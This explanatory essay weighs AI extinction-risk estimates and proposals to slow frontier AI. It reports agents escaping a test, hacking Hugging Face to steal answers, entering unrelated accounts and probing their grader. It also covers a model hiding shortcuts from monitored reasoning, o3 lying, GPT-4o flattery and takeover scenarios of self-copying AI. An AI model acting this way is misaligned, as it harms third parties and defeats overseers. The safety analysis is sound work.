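### More than 10 percent within a decade

Lin's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, stated much more clearly which outcome he was estimating. He gave his estimate on X while backing a colleague who had just resigned, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) brought it to a wide audience on 9 September. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes him on the risk: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade".

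Hubinger believes there is a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years, but he did not spell out how it would do so. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reproduces a BBC report that he called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about what they might become if the technology soon began to improve itself.

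Lin wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, but he gave the 10 percent estimate as his own. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* blurred this distinction by describing a warning that his company believes AI could do so within a decade. Anthropic may well share the general worry, but nothing in Lin's post presents 10 percent as the company's estimate.

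Lin may be less worried than Hubinger, even though his 20 percent is twice Hubinger's figure. Hubinger's figure is a minimum for extinction by about 2036, while Lin's has no deadline and may include futures in which everyone survives. In the published accounts, Lin gave no number for extinction itself. He called it only "not particularly likely", which could mean a 10 percent chance, in agreement with Hubinger, or a chance as low as 2 percent, in sharp disagreement with him.

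### Christiano's one in three

Christiano's best-known figure comes from the interview that Patel published on 16 November, the day after Lin's appeared. Christiano said there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Patel's introduction describes this as superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government", but the figure is not a probability of takeover, because a system could have that power and never use it.

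Christiano said the risk of a takeover within the year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought it would be well over 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed, without precautions that slowed them significantly. Assuming that only a superintelligence could take over, his two figures for full speed imply that once one exists, the chance of a takeover before the end of the year is more than 30 percent.

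This is more alarming than anything Lin is reported to have said, but it doesn't contradict him. Lin set no deadline, and a 10 percent risk this year is within his upper limit of 50 percent if the danger then passes. If the risk stayed at 10 percent every year, which Christiano does not claim, the total would pass 50 percent in the seventh year. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sums up Christiano's message as a 50 percent chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can, which is at the top of Lin's range.

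Christiano's scenario starts with an AI company handing more and more of its research to AI systems. Recursive self-improvement then makes progress too fast for the people in charge to follow. Christiano thinks companies' methods for assessing risk are probably too immature to detect when things start to go wrong.

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) outlines the rest in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. A large group of AI agents gains effective control of the company that made them and copies itself to computers outside the company. Billions of copies then take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet and finally overthrow the US government. Häggström compares the beginning to a much larger version of an earlier incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. He also says Christiano stressed how uncertain the timing is.

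According to Gibbs, Christiano said in his Toronto lectures that the AI systems could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut them down, they could spread confusion about what was going on. People might not know whether AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or a technology company was abusing it. That would make it hard for them to agree on who was attacking them and to organise a defence.

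The scenario does not have to end in extinction. Axios quotes Christiano as expecting that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" if that happens. The deaths he describes are possible rather than certain, and would not include everyone.

### What sceptics would say to the scenario

Werdmuller thinks the danger comes from people who deploy AI without understanding what it can do, and from those who seek to devalue human work for their own benefit. He accepts that AI could do serious harm, for instance if someone gives it access to nuclear weapons or designs it negligently. But he calls these human risks and says people are safe from "a science fiction super intelligence" that has not appeared.

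Werdmuller could answer Christiano that people make every important decision at the start of the scenario. Managers choose to hand research to agents they can't supervise and to continue despite poor security. Christiano would agree with much of this, since he complains about the same weaknesses. But he thinks people could make a careless decision and then be unable to reverse it, because the system would resist them. Werdmuller doesn't think such a system is coming. His main evidence is that it doesn't exist yet, but that is a weak argument because people are trying to build it.

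Other sceptics rely on their own experience of AI. One reader who uses it at work every day told Patel that he sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that models still lack basic learning abilities and that GPT-6 could not automate all office work, but he expects superintelligence by 2030. An office worker can judge today's models well from using them, but will learn little about whether AI is speeding up AI research.

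Steckler (2026), a former US Army company commander, makes a more detailed objection in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*. He takes the escapes and hacking seriously but doubts that they lead to military power. To win, he argues, AI would have to seize existing weapons, build its own, or get armed forces to stand down. He was once responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that even the drones need people to launch them, and that agents with total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none of this equipment.

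Steckler also doubts that the military will soon hand over its weapons to AI. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. He grants that a superintelligence might overcome any single obstacle, but thinks it unlikely to overcome all of them. If it had an even chance of overcoming each of four obstacles, its chance of overcoming all four would be about 6 percent.

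That calculation works only if the obstacles are independent. An AI system clever enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next, so the true chance could be much higher than 6 percent. AI would also need only one of three approaches to work: seizing weapons, building them or persuading soldiers not to fight. Christiano's remarks about allies and confusion suggest persuasion, which would leave the helicopters intact and their crews unsure whom to obey. Steckler would reply that officers would still have to order their troops to stand down, and the troops would have to obey.

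His case is strong against an overthrow within 12 months, because armies can't replace their equipment that fast. It is weaker against Lin's estimates, which have no deadline, so armed forces could have decades to automate. It barely applies to the *WALL-E* future, in which people hand over control because life is easier that way and no army has to be defeated.

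## What cutting research to a quarter of its pace would mean

Free Press Journal paraphrases Lin as responding to these dangers by calling on AI companies to slow their research to roughly a quarter of "the current rate", though the word "research" may be the reporter's. He argues that competition to ship models quickly leaves too little time for safety testing, and that a slower pace would give researchers time to improve safety practices and keep AI systems under human control. No published account specifies how long the slowdown would last, how to measure it, or what the plan is if one company refuses.

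Lin's reasons rule out slowing safety research to a quarter of its pace too. If companies did that, they would have four times as long but get a quarter as much done each month, so they would be just as unprepared when superhuman AI arrived. Lin presumably wants to slow only the research that makes models more capable. Companies would have trouble separating the two, because some research improves both safety and capability. For instance, a better method of grading a model's answers can make the model more honest and more capable.

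### What a company could cut to a quarter

A company could tell its researchers to spend only a quarter of their current hours making models more capable. But Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Those systems could keep working while the researchers did something else.

Cutting the computing power for experiments would slow people and AI systems alike, but perhaps not for long. Suppose this computing power quadruples every year. A single cut to a quarter would set the company back a year, after which it would advance as fast as before. To keep research at a quarter of its pace, the company would have to let its computing power quadruple only once every four years. Researchers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, thinks these efficiency gains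 are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, according to a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Fewer releases would most directly address Lin's complaint about shipping. A company that releases a major model every three months could release one a year, giving its testers four times as long with each. But research inside the company could continue at full speed. In *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, Vonk (2026) already sees a wide gap between the models the public can use and those running in the research labs. Christiano's takeover scenario begins with AI systems doing research inside a company.

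Lin probably cares most about gains in capability, since his forecast and his fears both concern what AI systems can do. Managers can't set these gains directly; they decide on hours and chips, then learn afterwards how capable the resulting model is. They may also be less sure of what they learn, because the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, as METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports.

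### How much time it would gain

The calculations that follow are illustrations. Only the 1.3 years and the quarter come from Lin.

If 1.3 years of progress remain before superhuman AI and all of it slows to a quarter of its pace, that progress would take 5.2 years. Counted from mid-November 2026, superhuman AI would arrive in early 2032 instead of early 2028.

Now suppose that only half of progress depends on the research that companies slow down, and the other half comes from something they leave alone, such as more chips. The overall rate is then 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.25) = 0.625 of the original, and the wait is about 2.1 years, so cutting the research to a quarter of its pace adds less than ten months. Even if the companies stopped that research altogether, the wait would be only 2.6 years, so they can't slow overall progress to a quarter of its pace by acting on half of what drives it.

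The effect looks larger for anything that grows by doubling. Jaffe and Sherburn found in TasteVal (2026) that AI's efficiency at choosing experiments doubles every three months. A measure growing at that rate doubles five times in 15 months and ends up 32 times as high. At a quarter of that pace, it doubles once a year, so it reaches only about 2.4 times its starting value in 15 months and takes five years to reach 32 times.

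Recursive self-improvement changes these calculations, because it makes the speed of research depend on how good AI systems already are. As saanyaojha explains in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, the pace of progress then depends more on computing power and less on human research labour.

Suppose that people and AI systems now contribute equally to the speed of research, and the AI contribution grows in step with progress. At full pace, superhuman AI would arrive after 1.3 years, when the AI contribution is 30 times today's level. How long it would take under a slowdown depends greatly on what companies slow down.

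| What companies slow | Wait for superhuman AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3 years |
| Only the work that people do, to a quarter | 1.5 years |
| All research, to a quarter of the speed it would otherwise have at each stage | 5.2 years |
| All research, to a quarter of today's speed, with no later increase | About 27 years |

If companies slow only their human researchers, AI systems soon do nearly all the work anyway, and the cut delays progress by two or three months. Progress would take four times as long only if companies also held back the AI systems' own research at every stage.

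The 27-year figure comes from taking "the current rate" literally. In this example, research at full pace speeds up more than fifteenfold before superhuman AI arrives, so companies that stay at a quarter of today's speed give up all of that acceleration in addition to the initial slowdown. Lin is very unlikely to have meant 27 years, but this reading best fits the words that Free Press Journal attributes to him.

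### Slowdown and pause

Lin asked for a slowdown, in which companies keep developing AI at a reduced pace. In a pause, they stop some or all frontier development for a period. If research then resumes at its old speed, a pause delays superhuman AI only by its own length, so a six-month pause would turn a wait of 1.3 years into 1.8 years. Companies would have to pause for 3.9 years to get the same delay as working steadily at a quarter of the pace. A pause is easier to check than a slowdown, because a training run is either going or not.

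There were calls for both that autumn, and at least one pause. In an essay on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had stopped training and evaluating its top models for a time in September. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), they said the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

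Christiano told Patel that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the companies could then no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Under his proposal, companies could still add chips and data, so if algorithms account for half of progress, AI would advance at half speed until security was good enough.

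Scientific American reports that Anthropic had earlier floated a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI development, loosely modeled on Cold War agreements on nuclear missiles. Its chief executive now rejects a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Otherwise, he wants to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", which is the same as Lin's position except that Amodei doesn't specify how much to slow down.

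### Amodei's two essays

The first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, came out on 12 September. People in this debate use "pacing" to mean intentionally slowing the development of AI capabilities. The economics writer Noah Smith, introducing a series by the Institute for Progress on his blog Noahpinion, says the biggest question is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

Amodei thinks the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes two developments that changed his view. One is recursive self-improvement, which he believes has begun across the industry, including at Anthropic. The other is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could build a lasting network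 of hijacked computers within six to twelve months.

Much like Lin, he wants companies to use the extra time to improve their monitoring and other daily operations, alignment work, tests, and interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model.

His plan had three steps:

1. Frontier AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Democratic governments and the industry work together to govern the pace of AI.
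3. The United States seeks coordination on AI safety with China while keeping its export controls.

None of these steps sets a speed. Vonk points out that Anthropic committed itself only to the first and asked others to do the rest. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, thought Amodei had not gone nearly far enough.

In the November sequel, Amodei outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. He also wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

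The effect of this wait on the pace of research depends on how long each generation of models takes. If a generation takes 180 days, a 90-day wait stretches it to 270, and progress continues at two thirds of its former pace. If AI systems cut the work to 20 days, even a 60-day wait stretches it to 80 and slows progress to Lin's quarter pace. The rule would slow companies only moderately today, but it would allow no more than about four to six generations a year, however fast AI research became.

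These figures assume that nobody makes progress during the wait, but people and older models could continue the research. The actual slowdown also depends heavily on what counts as "much stronger", since a company might make many small improvements and claim that none of them triggered the wait.

### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity measure

Altman and Brockman proposed in their November essay that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

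Under OpenAI's limits, a company may go as fast as it likes until it reaches a limit, and must then stop until its safeguards are ready. Lin's proposal to cut research to a quarter of its pace would give companies more time whether or not they used it well.

The limits need a measure. Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), had suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a huge collection of text. It doesn't measure the result of later training, mainly reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good answers and successful work.

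To calculate perplexity, developers give the pretrained model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. They average the logarithms of these probabilities and reverse the sign to get the loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower values of both are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

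KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI uses its own internal source code as the test text. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

| Model or stage | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
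|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

The differences look small for such large changes in ability. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. If that is still true, a company that agrees to stop at 0.70 can't know what a model at 0.71 will be able to do.

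Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls Pachocki's article valuable, publishes Anthropic's own losses and offers to work on shared measures, then raises three objections to using loss as the basis for a limit. His reply is milder than *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) suggests, which presents it as a verdict that OpenAI's brake would not work.

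Kaplan's main objection is that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. His evidence includes his scores for the following OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal capability index. The Rupture Brief reports the scores for GPT-4o and o1, and the Japanese site oaoage reports the other two.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
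| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but is much less capable than o3. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph, which shows little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the progress of those years.

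Kaplan also objects that a company can shift its loss by changing how it trains a model or formats the test, without making the model any less capable. He worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. He would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

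*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, by Ivanov, estimates how much a limit on perplexity could slow AI progress. Ivanov compared models of equal perplexity over time, using only models whose weights anyone can download. Their capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If this holds for the leading companies too, which Ivanov calls far from certain, freezing perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace. Lin's 1.3 years would become about 2.5. At 35 percent they would become 3.7, still well short of the 5.2 years at quarter pace.

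### Who would have to act, and who could check

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Who or what could check |
|---|---|---|
| Lin's quarter pace | AI companies | Nothing reported |
| Amodei, September | Companies, democratic governments, then the United States and China | Outside evaluators inside each company |
| Amodei, November | Legislators, then companies | Evaluators, auditors and a government that can block training |
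| Altman and Brockman | Companies, by agreement | Each company's own measurements; no outside verifier named |

The waiting times above all assume that the leading companies slow down together. If Anthropic alone cut its research to a quarter of its pace, a rival at full speed could still build superhuman AI in 1.3 years. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, made this point in an interview with Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026), *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*. In a collective action problem, everyone may be better off if all hold back, but each has a reason not to go first.

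Competing companies may also break the law if they agree to slow down. Amodei says even shared safety standards would need a narrow exemption from US antitrust law. Pachocki's proposal may partly avoid this problem, since Kaplan describes it as something each company could adopt on its own.

Outside evaluators are the most practical check in any of these plans. Ball reports that Anthropic promised them desks, badges and laptops, and a contract that lets them publish their findings without the company's approval. They could see how much computing power a team used, or whether a training run had stopped. They would find it harder to confirm that research had slowed to a quarter of its original pace, because they would need a figure for that pace and would have to recognise capability research under another name.

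Losses are easy to report but hard to compare, because each company tests its models on its own private code. Outsiders can compare the shapes of two companies' curves but not their heights, so a shared limit of 0.70 would mean something different at each company. The companies could all use the same test text, but they would have to keep it out of their training data, and differences in how they divide text into tokens could still affect the scores.

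To enforce a slowdown of research itself, a government would need to see much more of what happens inside companies. Clark lists some possible tools in his newsletter. Officials could define certain kinds of research as dangerous, track important AI researchers and monitor their computers, and require AI models to refuse work that speeds up AI research. They could also intervene on computing power worldwide or slow the production of advanced chips. Most of these tools do not exist yet. The July open letter from AI company employees, which Clark reprinted, said that the world lacks the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

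## Whether slowing down would make AI safer

Free Press Journal gives Lin's reasons for a slower pace in one sentence. Here they are as separate steps, along with two that the argument needs but that no press account attributes to him:

1. Competition makes AI companies ship models quickly. (Stated.)
2. That speed leaves too little time for safety testing. (Stated.)
3. Companies with more time would improve their safety practices. (Partly stated. Lin said researchers would have room to do this, but the argument needs them to do it.)
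4. Better practices would help keep AI under human control. (Stated.)
5. Less careful developers would not simply take the lead. (Needed.)
6. The extra safety would be worth what people lose by waiting. (Needed.)

Therefore, AI companies should slow down.

### Competition and the time for testing

The people who run AI companies largely accept the first step. Amodei writes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and the July open letter said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. These statements are weaker evidence than they seem, because an executive who blames competition is also excusing his own speed. Companies also treat safety and speed as a trade-off when something goes wrong, which is better evidence. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI (2026) introduced strict controls "at the cost of research velocity".

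Competition could also make companies safer. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. David Dalrymple, who works on AI safety at the British research agency ARIA, is even more hopeful. He thinks models become good when trained on written principles and bad when trained on large numbers of automatically graded tasks, and that customers will push companies towards training on principles.

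In *Pick Your Poison*, an August episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Mowshowitz answers Dalrymple by citing two OpenAI models. GPT-4o flattered its users so much that some of them still demand its return. People knew that o3 lied to them but used it anyway because it was the best reasoning model available. Mowshowitz concludes that customers want reliable models but want capable ones more. If he is right, competition gives companies some reason to test for faults that annoy customers, but much less reason to test for faults that customers like or never see.

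There is older evidence of companies putting release first. Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, weeks after releasing the model, according to Kahn and Nolan in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google may have finished the tests before the release and only been slow to write them up, but outsiders had no way to know during those weeks.

The best-documented case from 2026 is the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had turned off some of its models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack. Thousands of agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They also got into accounts on four other services unrelated to their assignment.

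OpenAI's staff had seen agents breaking out of test environments as early as May. But OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour in July to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

The outside investigators also had little time. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, without payment from the company. They had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine. Even if all three had been there every day, each would have had to read nearly 4,000 a day. They relied heavily on AI agents instead, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't think it deceived them, but they can't confirm that. Their work did not cover earlier incidents during training.

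It isn't clear that haste caused the attack. Mowshowitz blames incompetence, saying that nobody made sure the test environment was cut off from the internet or checked on it for a week. OpenAI says the environment had no direct internet access and that the models got out through a flaw nobody knew about. On either account, a longer test with nobody watching would only have given the agents more time. The attack also happened during a test before release, so a later release date would not have prevented it.

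A slower pace of research might have given OpenAI enough time to fix its test environments before the July attack. The first warnings came in May, about two months earlier. If progress had run at a quarter of its pace, models as capable as those in the attack would have arrived about eight months after the warnings, in early 2027. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calls relying on security alone a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months. At Lin's pace, the same progress would take two years.

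More testing also does little good if the test measures the wrong thing. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it is cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too. The model mentioned shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them. Anyone who judged it by its reasoning would have thought it had improved, and reading more of the reasoning would have made them more confident of this.

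Google did find the mistake, though, which required comparing what the model wrote with what it did. A company in a hurry could easily skip that comparison. So Lin's point about testing holds up if the extra time is used to check whether the tests work as well as to run more of them.

### What companies would do with more time

A company could slow down and spend the time on its products instead of on safety. But OpenAI gave up speed for safety when it added controls after the attack. Also for safety, Anthropic has delayed a pretraining run by six weeks and committed to trying out a 14-day wait before a new model helps with AI research.

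Critics point to commitments that Anthropic has dropped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a list by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. The list includes the third version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, in which the company abandoned its promises to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. It also includes a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally.

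Amodei replied that the company needs this flexibility. He also gave his own list of safety choices that cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model and strictly limiting biology questions. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, though he thinks circumstances left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The record suggests that a company may well use extra time for safety but will avoid committing to do so.

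Outside evaluators could check, but the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, says auditors have long told him that their top priority must be keeping companies willing to let them back in. Mowshowitz is less worried because he expects users to expose a dishonest model within about 48 hours of a clean safety report. Users can do this only with models available to the public, and the models in the Hugging Face attack included an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

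### Whether safety research has to wait for stronger models

Lin used to work on automated alignment research, which rests on the hope that AI systems will find a way to control superintelligence that people have not found. That hope leads to a serious objection to his proposal. If only a much stronger model can find such a method, slowing down would also delay the solution, and people might make little progress in the extra years.

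On this view, a company should wait to slow down until models are as useful as possible to safety researchers but people can still control them. If AI made safety research 100 times faster, a month of research then would accomplish more than eight years of research today. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a LessWrong post by a pseudonymous critic, argues that Anthropic is really following this strategy, racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then planning to pause and use its lead for alignment research.

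The plan fails if there is no lead to use. CA23 forecasts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month. Christiano told Patel that slowing down in the middle of very rapid progress would be "very costly and painful". For that month to be worth eight years, people would have to trust research by AI systems they had just built.

A steady slowdown avoids part of the objection, because safety researchers would still get stronger models, but less often. At a quarter of the pace, they would have four times as long to work with each model before a stronger one replaced it. The objection is much stronger against a long pause, in which no stronger model arrives.

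Researchers also have plenty to study in existing models. Cotra told Axios that after the agents in the Hugging Face attack had the answers, they went on to try to understand and manipulate the system that would score them. She compared this to students stealing an answer key and then looking for the surveillance footage so they could swap it. Researchers can already investigate why a model does this, but they can't be sure that a fix would still work on a model far more capable than they are, so the objection is only partly answered.

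### How much safety the time would buy

People who agree that more time would help disagree by years about how much is needed. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote in August that "with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well". If he is right, companies have little need to slow to a quarter of their pace, as Lin proposes. Amodei thinks the right choices, including some slowing, can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks getting the risks that low would take many years of slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence.

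The group has modelled how much several measures would delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues | 2–3 days, probably a slight underestimate |
| Waiting 14 days before each new model helps with AI research | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting 60–90 days | About 3.5–5 months |

The last row assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland considers generous. The results are very uncertain, but all fall far short of "many years". Lin's proposal would come much closer if it slowed all progress to a quarter of its pace, which would add 3.9 years to his forecast.

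Better practices inside companies would also leave some dangers unaddressed. Mowshowitz argues that even a 95 percent chance of solving alignment doesn't bring the chance of disaster down to 5 percent, because superintelligences that do exactly what their owners want would still compete for resources, and people could end up with no power. Safety testing could help prevent a takeover by a disobedient model, but it wouldn't prevent a *WALL-E* future in which obedient models gradually take over every decision because nobody can compete without them.

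### When only one company slows down

In the interview with Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, Jack Clark described slowing AI as a "collective action problem". The problem is easiest to see with two companies. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for each company.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

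A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each get by both slowing down.

This assumes that a company will benefit from winning. Suppose racing ahead has some chance of causing a disaster that leaves the winner with 0. If that chance is 20 percent, racing against a slower rival is worth 3.2 on average, still more than the 3 a company gets when both slow down. Above 25 percent, slowing down is better if the other company does too. The threshold would be much lower for a company that considered a disaster far worse than losing to a rival. But if B is already racing, A faces much of the danger whatever it does and still has a reason to race.

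So two companies can look at the same table and behave differently because one is more afraid of its own models. Fear alone doesn't solve the problem, since each company also has to trust the other, but a penalty could. If a regulator took 2 points from any company that raced, A would do better by slowing down whatever B did. Cotra essentially asks for this when she says everyone needs agreed rules "that are enforced uniformly and fairly".

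A leading company can slow down alone for only as long as its lead lasts. If it is a month ahead and drops to a quarter of its pace while its rival continues at full speed, the rival catches up after about 40 days. Slowing down alone might still do some good. Amodei concedes that a company at the front also speeds up the whole field, so rivals might slow down a little if the leader did, though they might also see a chance to win.

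The simplest solution would be for the companies to agree to slow down together, but US antitrust law makes this difficult because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they offer customers. A promise to release weaker models or delay releases could look like such an agreement. Mowshowitz thinks an antitrust waiver would be the easiest first step. It would let companies talk, test each other's models and make safety agreements without their lawyers blocking them.

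There is good reason for the law to restrict agreements between AI companies, because a few large ones could use safety as an excuse to keep prices high and newcomers out. A waiver limited to safety would reduce this danger. A speed limit set by the government would avoid it, since the companies wouldn't be making an agreement with each other. Lin reportedly addressed his appeal to the companies, which have the least legal freedom to act on it together.

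### China, open-weight models and theft

No US law binds developers in China. Some of them, such as DeepSeek, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and no government can recall. If the best of these models were six months behind those of US companies, and US companies slowed to a quarter of their pace, the Chinese models would catch up in eight months. Anyone could then retrain a model as capable as the US companies' models to remove its safeguards.

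This is Amodei's main reason for rejecting a pause. Lifland accepts that the US lead over China is far too short for the slowdown he wants, but he would still pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China's government were determined to race regardless, he would resume research only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

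Either view depends on what the Chinese government would do. Labenz, who has visited China, says that the government already reviews models before release and has imposed real delays, so it has some means of slowing its companies. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much less than an agreement on the speed of AI development, which would also require each country to have some way to check that the other was complying.

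Christiano uses the threat from China as an argument for stopping part of the research now. He told Patel that the leading companies' security isn't strong enough. If one of them built a very powerful model, became worried and held it back, somebody could steal the weights or the techniques behind them while the staff were studying the model. The thief would have no reason to wait, so the company's caution would gain very little time, and the company would then be racing a rival that had its technology.

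This is why he proposes halting work on algorithms until security improves. The focus on algorithms makes sense because a data centre is almost impossible to steal, whereas someone may be able to explain a research idea in a single conversation. A better algorithm also makes every chip more useful, including the thief's.

The proposal weakens the usual claim that the United States must go fast to stay ahead. If China can steal each advance within weeks, US companies lead by only a few weeks however fast they work, and working faster also advances China's models. But Chinese developers make their own discoveries too, and would keep making them while US companies improved their security. A halt would have little effect on the US lead if Chinese developers depend mainly on what they can copy, but otherwise the United States could lose that lead before the new security was ready.

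Tighter security would also conflict with other parts of a slowdown, such as outside evaluation. Evaluators need access to the models and research that a company is trying to protect, and each additional person with access adds to the risk of a leak.

### What people would lose by waiting

Amodei began his career as a biologist, looking for treatments for diseases that had affected his family, and went into AI because he thought it would be the best way to speed up that work. If he is right about AI's potential, some people who could have been cured will die during a slowdown.

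A rough calculation shows how large a gain in safety would outweigh those deaths. It assumes that Lin's proposal delays every medical benefit by 3.9 years, that a little over eight billion people are alive, and that extinction is the only danger.

| Lives that advanced AI would save each year | Deaths from the delay | Cut in extinction risk that would make up for them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.9 million | 0.05 percentage points |
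| 10 million | 39 million | 0.5 percentage points |
| About 60 million (every death in the world) | About 235 million | 3 percentage points |

Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent risk of extinction within a decade can easily justify the slowdown in the first two rows, and plausibly even in the third. If the risk is only 2 percent, the slowdown can't be worth it in the third row, because it would have to reduce the risk by more than 2 percentage points. The calculation leaves out future generations, who would strengthen the case for waiting, and the benefits AI might bring outside medicine, which would weaken it.

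Mowshowitz responds to concerns about delay by imagining that in 2020 somebody had offered you much safer AI on the condition that you would always be three months behind the best models. He thinks you would accept at once, since you would get the same future three months later. Only a person who believes that AI is improving explosively would see three months as a tragedy, and that belief is a large part of the case for worrying about AI.

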